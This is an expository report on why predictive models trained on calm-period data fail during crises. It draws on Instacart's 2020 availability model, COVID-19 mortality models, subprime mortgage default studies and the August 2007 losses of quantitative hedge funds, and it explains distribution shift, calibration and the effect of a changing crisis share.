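# How machine-learning models trained in calm periods fail in crises: cases from finance, hospitals and infrastructure

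## How a calm period and a stressed period differ for a trained model

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past examples to predict new ones. Lenders use such models to estimate which borrowers will default, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and grid operators to forecast the next day's electricity demand. Most of the past examples come from ordinary times, because crises are rare. When a market crashes or an epidemic arrives, the same formula is applied to conditions that have changed.

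Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, sends people into shops to pick customers' orders and uses a model to estimate how likely each item is to be on the shelf. From mid-March 2020, the accuracy of the company's availability measure fell from 93% to 61%, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). People who used to buy toilet paper now and then were emptying the shelves of it. Instacart retrained the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, which made the sample smaller but more recent, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%. Because Instacart made several changes at once and shopping habits kept changing too, it is unclear from these figures how much of the recovery came from the shorter training window.

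A *regime* is a stretch of time in which the data follow roughly one pattern. A *stressed period* is a regime of crisis or unusual strain. Analysts have to identify it using evidence from outside the model, such as market volatility, hospital load or a lockdown order. If they called a period stressed because a model had failed in it, the claim that models fail in stressed periods would be true by definition.

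### What can shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It has three special cases, which differ in what changes and what stays the same. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, a hospital study by Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), uses the same three cases but calls label shift "prior probability shift".

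| Term | Finance | Hospital | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | Months of quiet share prices, then a crash | An ordinary winter, then an epidemic wave | Normal working weeks, then a lockdown |
| Distribution shift: any difference | Loan applications in a recession do not resemble those of the boom | Patients in the epidemic do not resemble last year's | Hourly demand does not resemble last spring's |
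| Covariate shift: the inputs change, their relation to the outcome holds | More applicants carry heavy debts, but people with a given debt default as often as before | More patients are over 80, but patients of that age die at the same rate | More days reach 35 °C, but a day at 35 °C draws the same power |
| Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common, its signs stay the same | Defaults triple, but the files of defaulters look as they always did | Pneumonia spreads, but looks the same on an X-ray | Line faults multiply, but each produces the same sensor readings |
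| Concept shift: the relation between inputs and outcome changes | The same credit score goes with more defaults | The same blood results go with a different risk of death, because the disease is new | A cold Tuesday morning draws less power, because the offices are shut |

The border between label shift and concept shift is not sharp. When an outcome becomes more common, its probability given the same inputs usually rises too, so in a sense the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a classifier trained in August on a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with pneumonia. In January it classifies 5% of patients as positive. They suggest the true rate is probably higher, because the classifier still applies the old, low base rate to ambiguous images.

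Under pure label shift, the model's predictions can be corrected with Bayes' rule, by multiplying each patient's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. If the true rate goes from 0.1% to 5%, that ratio is about 53, and a patient to whom the old model gave a 2% risk now has a risk of about 52%. Concept shift has no such formula, so it makes sense to keep that term for changes that a new base rate can't explain. Instacart's trouble looks mostly like concept shift in this sense, because which products ran out, and where, had changed along with how many.

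Real shifts are rarely of just one kind. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, studied six sources of medical data and concluded that they could not guarantee any of the textbook assumptions; several kinds of change could occur together. Shifts can also occur without a crisis. In the 2008 to 2019 records that Fernández-Narro and colleagues examined, a major source of shift was the hospital's move to the next edition of the international diagnosis codes.

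### Ranking, probabilities and alerts

Whether a shift does damage depends partly on what one measures. *Discrimination* is a model's ability to put cases in the right order. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which medical papers often call the c-statistic. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% has the event. A *decision threshold* is the cut-off above which a prediction triggers an action, such as an alert on a ward or the refusal of a loan.

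The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so neither the frequency of the outcome nor the choice of threshold affects it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* adopts it for that reason. This property makes the AUROC convenient for comparing models but dangerous for monitoring them in a crisis. Suppose five patients have predicted risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 8%, and the alert threshold is 6%. One alert goes off. Then an epidemic raises an input that all five share, such as body temperature, and this triples everyone's predicted odds. The risks become roughly 3%, 6% (just under the threshold), 8%, 11% and 21%. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is too if the same patients fall ill, but three alerts go off instead of one.

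In England's first COVID-19 wave, a model could rank people well by their risk of death and still give probabilities that were far off. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (Williamson, Tazare and colleagues, 2022) used the records of almost 12 million adults to predict death from COVID-19 within 28 days. One of its models used age, illnesses and other personal characteristics, but no information about how much virus was circulating.

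| 28-day period | Deaths | Observed risk | Mean predicted risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 455 | 0.0038% | 0.0038% | 0.924 |
| Second | 4,471 | 0.0374% | 0.0038% | 0.934 |
| Third | 1,246 | 0.0104% | 0.0037% | 0.941 |

Deaths rose tenfold, but the prediction did not change and the AUROC rose slightly. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have thought the model was working very well. The example is somewhat artificial, because Williamson and colleagues left out infection levels on purpose and knew that the predictions would stay flat. But a model trained in a calm period likewise cannot account for changes in anything that did not vary while its data were being collected. When the researchers added estimates of infection prevalence, the mean predicted risk for the second period was 0.0354%, close to the observed risk.

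Models can also overestimate risk in a crisis. In a Barcelona cohort, *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* found that observed mortality stayed near 20% over three waves while the mean prediction rose from 18.1% to 23.5%. The AUROC fell from 0.837 to 0.789, but the difference was not statistically significant. Slow change can cause similar errors without a crisis. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, its average prediction in Britain and Ireland rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, with no systematic decline in the AUROC. They judge that calibration is typically more fragile than discrimination, which the AUROC measures.

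The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose an alert catches 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and also goes off for 10% of those who will not. If 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it produces 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two in three are right. If only 100 deteriorate, it produces 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so fewer than half are right, even though the AUROC is the same. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* reports this pattern for 2,892 later COVID-19 admissions at the six hospitals where the tool had first been validated. A smaller share of the flagged patients went on to die or need a ventilator, probably because both outcomes had become rarer, while other measures of performance fell only modestly.

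Some of these failures are easy to repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Silesian intensive-care units, distinguishes *level drift*, in which all the risks are off by a common factor and a new baseline corrects them, from *structural drift*, in which the weights of individual inputs have changed and the model must be re-estimated. In the study's data from 2010 to 2020, many individual associations had changed, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly offset one another. Moving the threshold is even easier. Instacart has said that its models adapt slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations, and that in the meantime it moves its cut-offs for showing an item as available, without training anything new. Neither a new baseline nor a new threshold helps if the model has started to rank cases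 wrongly.

### The crisis-share identity

How much worse should one expect a model to do when stressed periods become more common? For a fixed model there is an exact answer, which needs only the error in each regime and the *crisis share*, the fraction of a data set that comes from stressed periods. Call the model's error in calm periods C and its error in crisis K. If the crisis share is t in the training mix and u in use, then

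error in the training mix = (1 − t) × C + t × K

error in use = (1 − u) × C + u × K

and subtracting the first line from the second leaves

**error in use − error in the training mix = (u − t) × (K − C).**

A model's average error can rise even if its error on calm days and its error on crisis days both stay the same, because crisis days become more common. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) proves this as a lemma. Suppose a model's error is 10% on calm days and 30% on crisis days. If crisis days make up 5% of the training data, its average error there is 9.5 + 1.5 = 11%. If they make up 40% of the days when the model is in use, its average error rises to 6 + 12 = 18%. The seven-point increase is the rise in the share of crisis days (0.35) multiplied by the 20-point gap between the two errors.

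The gap closes if the two crisis shares match, or if the model does equally well in both regimes. Poudel recommends adjusting the mix of the training data rather than switching to another type of model. However, raising the benchmark's crisis share from 5% to 40% closes the gap only because the benchmark error rises to 18%. The model's user is no better off until refitting on the new mix lowers K, and refitting may also raise C. Poudel acknowledges that changing the training mix may not recover the lost performance.

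The identity works for errors that average over cases, such as the share of wrong predictions, but not for the AUROC, which compares cases with each other across regimes. It also assumes that the crisis during use is similar to the one in the training data. If the new crisis is different enough to raise the model's crisis error from 30% to 45%, overall error is 6 + 18 = 24%. Seven of the thirteen extra percentage points then come from the larger share of crisis cases, and the other six (0.4 × 15) come from the higher error rate in the new crisis.

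### Three causes of failure

The simplest cause is that training data contains few crises. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that financial crises occur once every 43 years, so the financial system produces terabytes of data a day but little on the events that matter most. Even the crises on record may go unused. *Language Modeling for the Future of Finance* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, found that researchers use less data from around 2009 and 2020, the years most useful for a stress test.

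Under-representing crises in the training data does harm because the usual fitting procedure minimises average error. If crises make up 5% of the data, a change to the model that removes one point of error in calm periods lowers average error even if it adds nearly 19 points in crises. The problem is worse when the data contains no crises. Poudel constructs two possible worlds with identical calm periods and different crises. Calm data cannot show which world the model is in, so every learning method risks some excess error that more calm data will not reduce.

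A different cause is concept shift: the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that the old examples are misleading as well as few. Telling this apart from under-representation takes some work, since both show up as a drop in performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method. Their running example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. They first train a second classifier to tell the two data sets apart. Cases that it cannot confidently assign to either are common to both, and make up a shared middle ground. The total loss then splits into three steps:

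1. from the training data to the shared cases, with outcomes as in training: did familiar but harder cases become more frequent?
2. on the shared cases, from the old outcomes to the new ones: did the relation change?
3. from the shared cases to the new data, with the new outcomes: how much comes from cases that were rare or absent in training?

If the second term is large, the model needs newly labelled data or different inputs. If the first dominates, reweighting the old data may be enough, and if the third does, someone has to collect examples of the unfamiliar cases. Cai and colleagues admit that the boundary between the first and third terms is somewhat arbitrary, and this report counts both as under-representation. The method also needs some labelled outcomes from the new period, which may not exist in the first weeks of a crisis. A lender, for example, does not learn who has defaulted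 until the payments are overdue.

The next crisis may differ from the last, so even a training set with plenty of crisis data can be the wrong one. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that all financial crises grow from the same three weaknesses (high borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and opacity) but that each is "unique in detail". Regulators generally learn only afterwards which data would have been useful. The claim is about finance, but Williamson and colleagues found a milder form of the problem within a single epidemic. They fitted their infection-aware model to the rise of the wave, leaving out the last 28 days, when the wave was declining. The model predicted a mean risk of 0.0195% for those days, against an observed 0.0104%.

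These causes imply different results, so we can test them against cases. If crisis data was too scarce, adding records of old crises should help in a new one. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, only data from the new period should help, and a small amount of recent data should work better than a large amount of older data, as Instacart assumed. If each crisis is different, a model trained on the last one may do no better in the next than a model trained on a calm period, and possibly worse.

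### Labelling the stressed period

Comparing calm and stressed periods requires a way to decide which days were stressed. The simplest is to set a threshold on an indicator, such as market volatility or the number of occupied intensive-care beds, and count any day above it as stressed. Researchers can also split the data at a known date, such as 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization characterised COVID-19 as a pandemic. Dates are easy to defend but crude, since hospitals and shops did not all come under strain on the same day.

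A third way is to infer the regime from the data with a hidden-state model. In this model, the world switches between a few unobserved states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces observations with their own average and spread. Poudel fits a two-state model to the daily returns and 20-day volatility of share indices, and labels the more volatile state the crisis.

All three ways of labelling periods can use information that nobody had at the time. Setting a cut-off at the top tenth of volatility requires the whole record, including later years. A hidden-state model that labels a complete series uses later days to classify earlier ones, so it may mark a bad Monday as the start of a crisis only because of the weeks that followed. If a crisis lasts 60 days, a calm model might have an error of 30% during it and a special crisis model 20%. With hindsight labels, the switch happens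 on the first day and the error is 20%. If a live indicator needs 20 days to cross its threshold, the calm model runs for a third of the crisis and the average error is 23.3%. The delay removes a third of the apparent benefit, and any false alarms in calm periods could reduce it further. The same problem affects forecasts of the gap between calm and crisis performance. In a test on ten share indices, Poudel's penalty for a mismatched crisis share had a correlation of 0.729 with the actual gap when computed from the crisis share that later occurred, but only 0.084 when computed from the training window alone.

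Splitting data at random also gives a model hindsight. If researchers randomly divide a decade of records that includes a crisis into a training set and a test set, the model trains on some days of the crisis and is tested on others. Zhou and colleagues found that, on several of their data sets, this overstates how well a model would have done in use. Yet none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health accounted for time when evaluating its models.

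## Subprime mortgage default models, 1997 to 2008

Most of the American foreclosures of 2007 and 2008 came from mortgages issued in 2005 and 2006, near the top of a housing boom. Many were *subprime* loans, made to people with recent credit problems. Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many of these borrowers would default, and the estimates were far too low. One explanation is that lenders had stopped checking borrowers properly, so a given credit score no longer indicated the same risk of default as in the older data. Another is that the models were usable, but the people using them thought a fall in house prices was unlikely. Records of earlier housing crashes would help if users had only misjudged the odds of a crash, but could do harm if the relationship between the inputs and default had changed.

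### From credit score to default probability

A default model for new loans uses what the lender knows when it issues each loan. The best-known inputs are the *FICO score* and the *loan-to-value ratio*. The FICO score summarises a person's credit history as a number, nearly always between 500 and 800, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a percentage of the house's value, so someone who borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 house has a ratio of 90%.

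The usual method is *logistic regression*. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. The weights are the ones that best fit the data on past loans. A given change in one input multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, whatever the other inputs are.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a model of this kind to defaults within 24 months of issue on about 267,500 subprime loans from 1997 to 2000. Besides the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, they included the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had fully documented income and assets. For fully documented loans, their weights imply that a score 70 points lower multiplies the odds of default by about 1.9, and that each extra percentage point of interest multiplies them by about 1.26. A 10% risk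 of default would therefore rise to about 17% with a score 70 points lower, and to about 25% if the interest rate were also two points higher.

### What selling the loans changed

All these inputs are *hard information*, which an outsider can verify. A loan officer can also collect what economists call *soft information*, which is difficult to prove to anyone else, such as whether the applicant's job looks insecure or an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. This takes time, but a lender that keeps its loans has good reason to do it, because it bears the loss when a borrower defaults.

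*Securitisation* weakens a lender's reason to collect soft information. The lender sells its loans, and investors buy securities backed by pools of these loans. Investors cannot verify soft information, so they pay according to the hard information alone, and a careful lender gets no more for its loans than a careless one. The share of new subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

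Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and the same loan-to-value ratio, and 20 of them would default. A lender that interviews them turns away 15 of those 20. It issues 85 loans, 5 of which (5.9%) default. If the lender stops interviewing, it issues all 100 loans and 20 default. A model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 5.9%, because none of its inputs has changed.

In the formal version of this argument, a lender collects soft information only if it is likely enough to end up keeping the loan. Investors are fully rational, so they expect worse loans and pay less for them. The old default formula still fails because its weights reflect the old screening. The fitted weights may show a trace of this. Among borrowers with incomplete documents, a higher loan-to-value ratio went with a slightly *lower* risk of default in 1997–2000. Rajan and colleagues suggest one possible reason,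 that lenders had screened these borrowers especially hard. If so, the weight was valid only as long as that screening continued.

Soft information leaves no record, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of it in interest rates. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained only 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most, and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores. Lenders may have relied more on credit scores because the scores became more accurate, but that would not make a default model's errors grow. Cheaper funding might have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but that would probably have widened the spread of rates at a given score.

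Rajan and colleagues regard this as a case of the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated from past behaviour can change when people respond to the rules or models applied to them. This is concept shift caused partly by the use of the model. A lender that knows how investors value loans can adjust which loans it issues, whereas a virus does not respond to a hospital's risk score. The researchers therefore warn that lenders and banks can undermine regulations that rely on default models, such as the international Basel II rules on how much capital a bank must hold.

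### The 1997–2000 model on later loans

Rajan and colleagues then applied the model, with its weights fixed, to each later year's loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the mean errors they report.

| Year of loan | Actual default rate | Predicted default rate | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 |
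| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted rate halved, but the actual rate fell much less. Borrowers looked safer because their average credit score had risen from 611 to 639. The last row probably understates the actual rate, because the data end in May 2008, before some of the 2006 loans had reached 24 months.

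The shortfall was largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among the 2006 loans, a score 70 points lower went with an error about 8 percentage points larger. Even after yearly refitting on all earlier loans, the model's error for 2006 was 20.1 percentage points for borrowers with incomplete documents, compared with 9.8 points for those with full documents. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's made a correction in the same direction, raising its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

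The model had also become worse at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so a new baseline would not have fixed it. By a measure suited to yes-or-no outcomes, its predictions explained 7% of the variation in defaults in the training years, about 3% in 2001 and 1% in 2006.

In 2001 and 2002, the refitted model's errors were no larger for borrowers with incomplete documents than for other borrowers. A gap appeared only in 2003. If lost soft information were the whole cause, the gap should have been there from the start. Lenders moved to securitisation at different times, which might explain a delay, but something else probably contributed to the errors in 2001 and 2002.

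As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the exercise using only loans from the period of low securitisation. They trained the model on loans with incomplete documents from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults on those from 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults on those from 2000. The predictions were about one percentage point too low in both years, against actual default rates of 11.0% and 11.9%, and neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000. The method therefore does not always underpredict defaults by several points. The 24 months after the 2000 loans were made included the American recession of 2001, which suggests that a mild downturn was not enough to make the model fail.

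These figures are from the January 2009 working paper. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), covers the same loan years and makes the same argument. It adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased, as one would expect if lenders were no longer using private knowledge of the borrower to set the rate.

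### A known relation and an unlikely crash

In the autumn of 2008, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, put most of the blame on expectations about house prices. They split the growth in foreclosures over time into two factors:

**growth in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to prices × change in prices**

or, in symbols, df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt. Investors could have gone wrong on either factor. They might not have known how borrowers would behave when prices fell, or they might have known and not expected prices to fall.

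To find out which, the researchers put themselves in the position of an analyst in 2005 with data up to 2004. This analyst had little to go on because subprime lending was new. Almost all the loans on record dated from 1998 or later, and house prices had not fallen in that time. The industry's usual data set followed individual loans and had little from before 1999. But a set of Massachusetts property records went back to the late 1980s and included a period of falling prices. It followed *ownerships*, from the purchase of a home until the owner sold it or lost it to foreclosure.

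Estimates of default risk depend on whether the data track individual loans or a family's ownership of a house. Suppose a family buys a house in 2000, refinances in 2002 and 2004, and loses the house in 2007. The loan records show two loans repaid in full and one default, while the ownership record shows one purchase that ended in foreclosure. Loan records therefore make borrowers look safer, especially in a boom, when easy refinancing can hide that a family could not otherwise have kept up its payments.

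Gerardi and colleagues concluded that an analyst could have estimated how sensitive foreclosures were to house prices with some accuracy, though not easily. Given the true path of house prices, models fitted to data up to 2004 would have forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007. Models fitted to loan records would have forecast a smaller rise than models fitted to ownership records, and a smaller rise than the one that occurred. It is somewhat surprising that the loan-record models would still have forecast a large rise, because they had to extrapolate from rising prices to falling ones.

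Analysts at the time also seem to have understood how sensitive losses were to house prices. In August 2005 a large investment bank published a report on a typical pool of that year's subprime loans. It projected losses of 17% in a "meltdown" scenario, in which house prices fell by 5%. When Gerardi and colleagues wrote, the market price of an index of such securities implied losses of 18.3%. But the bank gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for a scenario in which prices rose by 5% and 15% for one in which they rose by 11%.

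At a probability of 5%, a loss of 17% adds only 0.85 percentage points to the expected loss, so an investor who trusted the report had little reason not to invest. A single crash cannot show that the 5% was too low, because events with that probability do happen. Gerardi and colleagues take no position on whether the fall in prices was predictable. The 18.3% is a market estimate from the middle of a crisis, not a count of losses already suffered.

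### Lenders' behaviour against house prices

Gerardi and colleagues argue that careless lending was not the main cause. They found that the loans of 2005 and 2006 were riskier than earlier ones, but not by enough to explain their defaults, since even the average 2006 loan defaulted more often than the riskiest category of 2004 loans. This is good evidence against covariate shift, in which only the mix of borrowers changes, but not against Rajan and colleagues' argument that borrowers got worse in ways that were not recorded.

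A better test is to give a default model actual house prices and see how much error remains. Rajan and colleagues did this for loans made in 2005 and 2006, using average house-price growth in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan.

| Mean shortfall in predicted defaults (percentage points) | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
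| Refitted on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices as an input | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting alone removed more than 40% of the error on 2005 loans. The improvement came from recent data rather than crisis data, since none of the added loans had been through a national fall in house prices in its first two years. This supports the claim that the relation had changed. However, a lender could not have gained the full benefit, because the 24-month outcomes of loans from late 2004 were not complete until late 2006.

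Accounting for house prices then reduced the error by a further 3.4 points for 2005 and 9 points for 2006. Rajan and colleagues say that roughly half of the error left after refitting remains. The shares are 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006. Of the fixed model's error, about a third remains for 2005 and a quarter for 2006.

Lenders may not be responsible for all of that remainder. A state average misses streets and towns where prices fell further. The training data also contained few cases of falling prices, so the model may have underestimated how sharply defaults rise once people owe more than their house is worth. Gerardi and colleagues' own models also often predicted too few defaults, even with the true prices. They give a hidden decline in lending standards and a poor model of how prices affect defaults as possible reasons, and say that no research had managed to separate the two.

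The loans of 2001 to 2004 are the strongest evidence for a change in lending, because national house prices did not fall in the two years after any of them were made. The fixed model's predictions for these loans were already 4 to 8 points too low, and adding house prices to the refitted model made little difference. This suggests that the 1997–2000 model began to fail during the boom, when an indicator of market stress would not have given a warning.

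Whether securitisation caused the change is less certain. Rajan and colleagues had no data on how much each lender securitised, so they relied on a trend over time, and much else changed in those years. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, compared privately securitised loans with similar loans that were not securitised. The securitised loans did worse overall, and among prime loans with adjustable rates, they became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. But in the baseline estimates for subprime loans, the securitised ones defaulted less often. This is evidence against the theory but does not refute it. If lenders do not know in advance which loans they will be able to sell, they may screen all of them less, and a comparison of sold with unsold loans would miss the effect.

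### The same failure without securitisation

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) ran a broader test using millions of American mortgages, both prime and subprime, issued from 2004 to 2016. They trained a separate model on each of the 13 years of loans and used each model to predict defaults for every year. The private securitisation market had collapsed by about 2008, so if private securitisation had been the only cause of instability, models trained and tested on later loans should have been stable.

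Even when Kiefer and Mayock gave it the actual later path of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, a model trained on 2009 loans predicted 42% too many defaults among the home-purchase loans of 2015. Supplying those paths did reduce the errors for 2007. A model trained on the purchase loans of 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults without them and 12% too few with them. For refinanced loans, the shortfall fell from 52% to 32%.

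Their main explanation does not require any change in how carefully lenders check borrowers. Suppose two people each buy a $200,000 house, one with a loan of $180,000 and the other with a loan of $120,000. If prices rise by 10%, either of them can sell and repay the loan in an emergency, so the loan-to-value ratio is a weak predictor of default. If prices fall by 15%, the house is worth $170,000, and only the person with the smaller loan can still sell and repay. The initial ratio then becomes a better predictor of who will owe more than the house is worth, though the link between owing more than that and defaulting may stay the same.

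Kiefer and Mayock found in a national household survey that the link between loan-to-value ratios and negative equity had strengthened by 2009. Around 2000, a ratio ten points higher raised the chance of owing more than the house was worth two years later by about one percentage point. For households surveyed in 2009, it raised that chance by more than five points.

The weights in the default models changed accordingly. Among purchase loans from 2007, borrowers with almost no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with a loan-to-value ratio below 60%, other things equal. Among loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. Defaults were much rarer overall among the 2016 loans, but that alone would have shrunk the difference roughly sixfold, and it shrank about twentyfold.

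The two accounts are partly compatible. Even if the relation between house prices and defaults is stable, as Gerardi and colleagues describe, it will look like concept shift in any model that lacks future prices as an input, and no lender has those when it issues a loan. But this does not explain the loans of 2001 to 2004, for which errors grew even though prices kept rising. Most plausibly, changes in lending caused much of the early error and the fall in prices caused most of the jump in 2006.

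### Training on earlier downturns

Rajan and colleagues argue that training a failed model on a longer history, a common remedy, is likely to make matters worse because it mixes loans from periods in which the same score meant different things. They advise waiting until enough data has accumulated under the new conditions and assuming unusually high risk in the meantime. The findings of Gerardi and colleagues suggest that older data can help. The Massachusetts records were old, came from a single state and covered mostly ordinary mortgages, yet they improved the estimate of what falling prices would do. They could not have improved the estimate of how likely a fall was, because a few past crashes are weak evidence of the probability of the next.

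Kiefer and Mayock's year-by-year comparison shows that a model's accuracy depends heavily on how well its training period matches the period of use. Their model trained on the purchase loans of 2007, the worst year, predicted 12% too many defaults for 2008 but 363% too many for 2015. The model trained on 2015 loans predicted 84% too few for 2007. To choose between a model trained on crisis loans and one trained on calm-period loans, a lender would need to know when issuing a loan what the next two years would be like.

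Kiefer and Mayock also tried a *random forest*, which combined the votes of 2,000 decision trees and can represent much more complicated relations than logistic regression, but its predictions for other years were usually worse. The comparison put the forest at a slight disadvantage, because it labels each loan as a default or not, and the researchers had set the cut-off for that label using loans from 2004. They also tested only the predicted number of defaults, not the ranking of borrowers by risk. The ranking may be all that matters to a lender that only wants to turn away the riskiest applicants.

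Finally, they trained both kinds of model on loans from a mixture of good and bad years. This generally made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. The drawback of such a mixture is that a model without information about which kind of year is coming will predict a default rate somewhere in between. If defaults run at 2% in good years and 12% in bad ones, a model trained on equal numbers of loans from each will predict about 7% for an average borrower, too high in the good years and too low in the bad ones.

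## Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. They traded shares, not mortgages, and the share market rose on the first two days of heavy losses. Nearly all were *quantitative* funds, which pick shares with statistical models rather than analysts' judgement. The most likely cause was the funds' own trading. Many held similar positions, and when one sold, the price changes pushed others into selling too. As in the Lucas critique, the models' users changed the data, but within days instead of years.

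### A market-neutral rule

A fund with a *long* position owns a share and gains when its price rises. A fund takes a *short* position by borrowing a share and selling it, and gains if it can buy the share back for less. A *market-neutral* fund holds about as much short as long, so its gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market roughly cancel out.

Funds keep their models secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple *contrarian* rule on American shares. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

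**position in a share = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)**

where N is the number of shares. Suppose four shares moved by +3%, +1%, −1% and −3% yesterday, so the average is zero. A fund with $100 million on each side shorts $75 million of the first and $25 million of the second, and buys $25 million of the third and $75 million of the fourth. If each share moves back by 1% today, the fund makes $2 million.

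Investors' return depends on how much of their money supports the positions. A $2 million profit is a 2% return on $100 million of capital, or 8% if lenders allow the fund to hold the same positions with only $25 million. The *leverage ratio*, long plus short positions divided by capital, is 2:1 in the first case and 8:1 in the second. If each share instead moves another 1% in the previous day's direction, the fund loses 2% or 8% of its capital.

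The rule makes money partly by supplying other investors with *liquidity*, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. It buys what others are eager to sell and usually gets a slightly better price for doing so. It loses when prices keep moving the same way for days, as they do when someone is selling a very large portfolio. The rule relies on the kind of regularity that the funds' models found in past prices, although it has no fitted weights and so is not itself a trained model.

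By 2007, trading on that regularity earned much less than before. Ignoring trading costs, which would have been very large, the rule earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. Competition was one reason. The hedge funds in the two relevant categories of a large industry database managed over $160 billion at the start of 2007. Funds could keep up their returns by borrowing more. Matching the 1998 return in 2006 required leverage of almost 8:1.

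### The week of 6 August

| Day | Contrarian rule at 2:1 | Contrarian rule at 8:1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Monday looked normal by this measure. On Tuesday the rule began to lose money, although the share, bond and currency markets were unremarkable. Wednesday's loss was more than twice as large. On Thursday the share market fell as well, and by the close the three-day loss at 2:1 leverage was 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the rule's 2006 record. At 8:1 leverage, the loss was a little over a quarter of the fund's capital.

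The rule recovered most of its loss on Friday. At 2:1 leverage it ended the week down only 0.43%, but many funds had reduced their positions by then and missed part of the rebound. A fund with 8:1 leverage and $100 million on Monday evening would have had about $75 million left on Thursday evening. It would have recovered to about $93 million on Friday if it had kept all its positions, but only to about $84 million if it had kept half.

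Funds reported losses of a similar size. One Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by Wednesday, Tykhe Capital's largest fund had lost about 20%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. According to *Billion-dollar losses as quant funds battle volatility surge*, AQR Capital Management, Barclays Global Investors and D. E. Shaw also disclosed significant losses.

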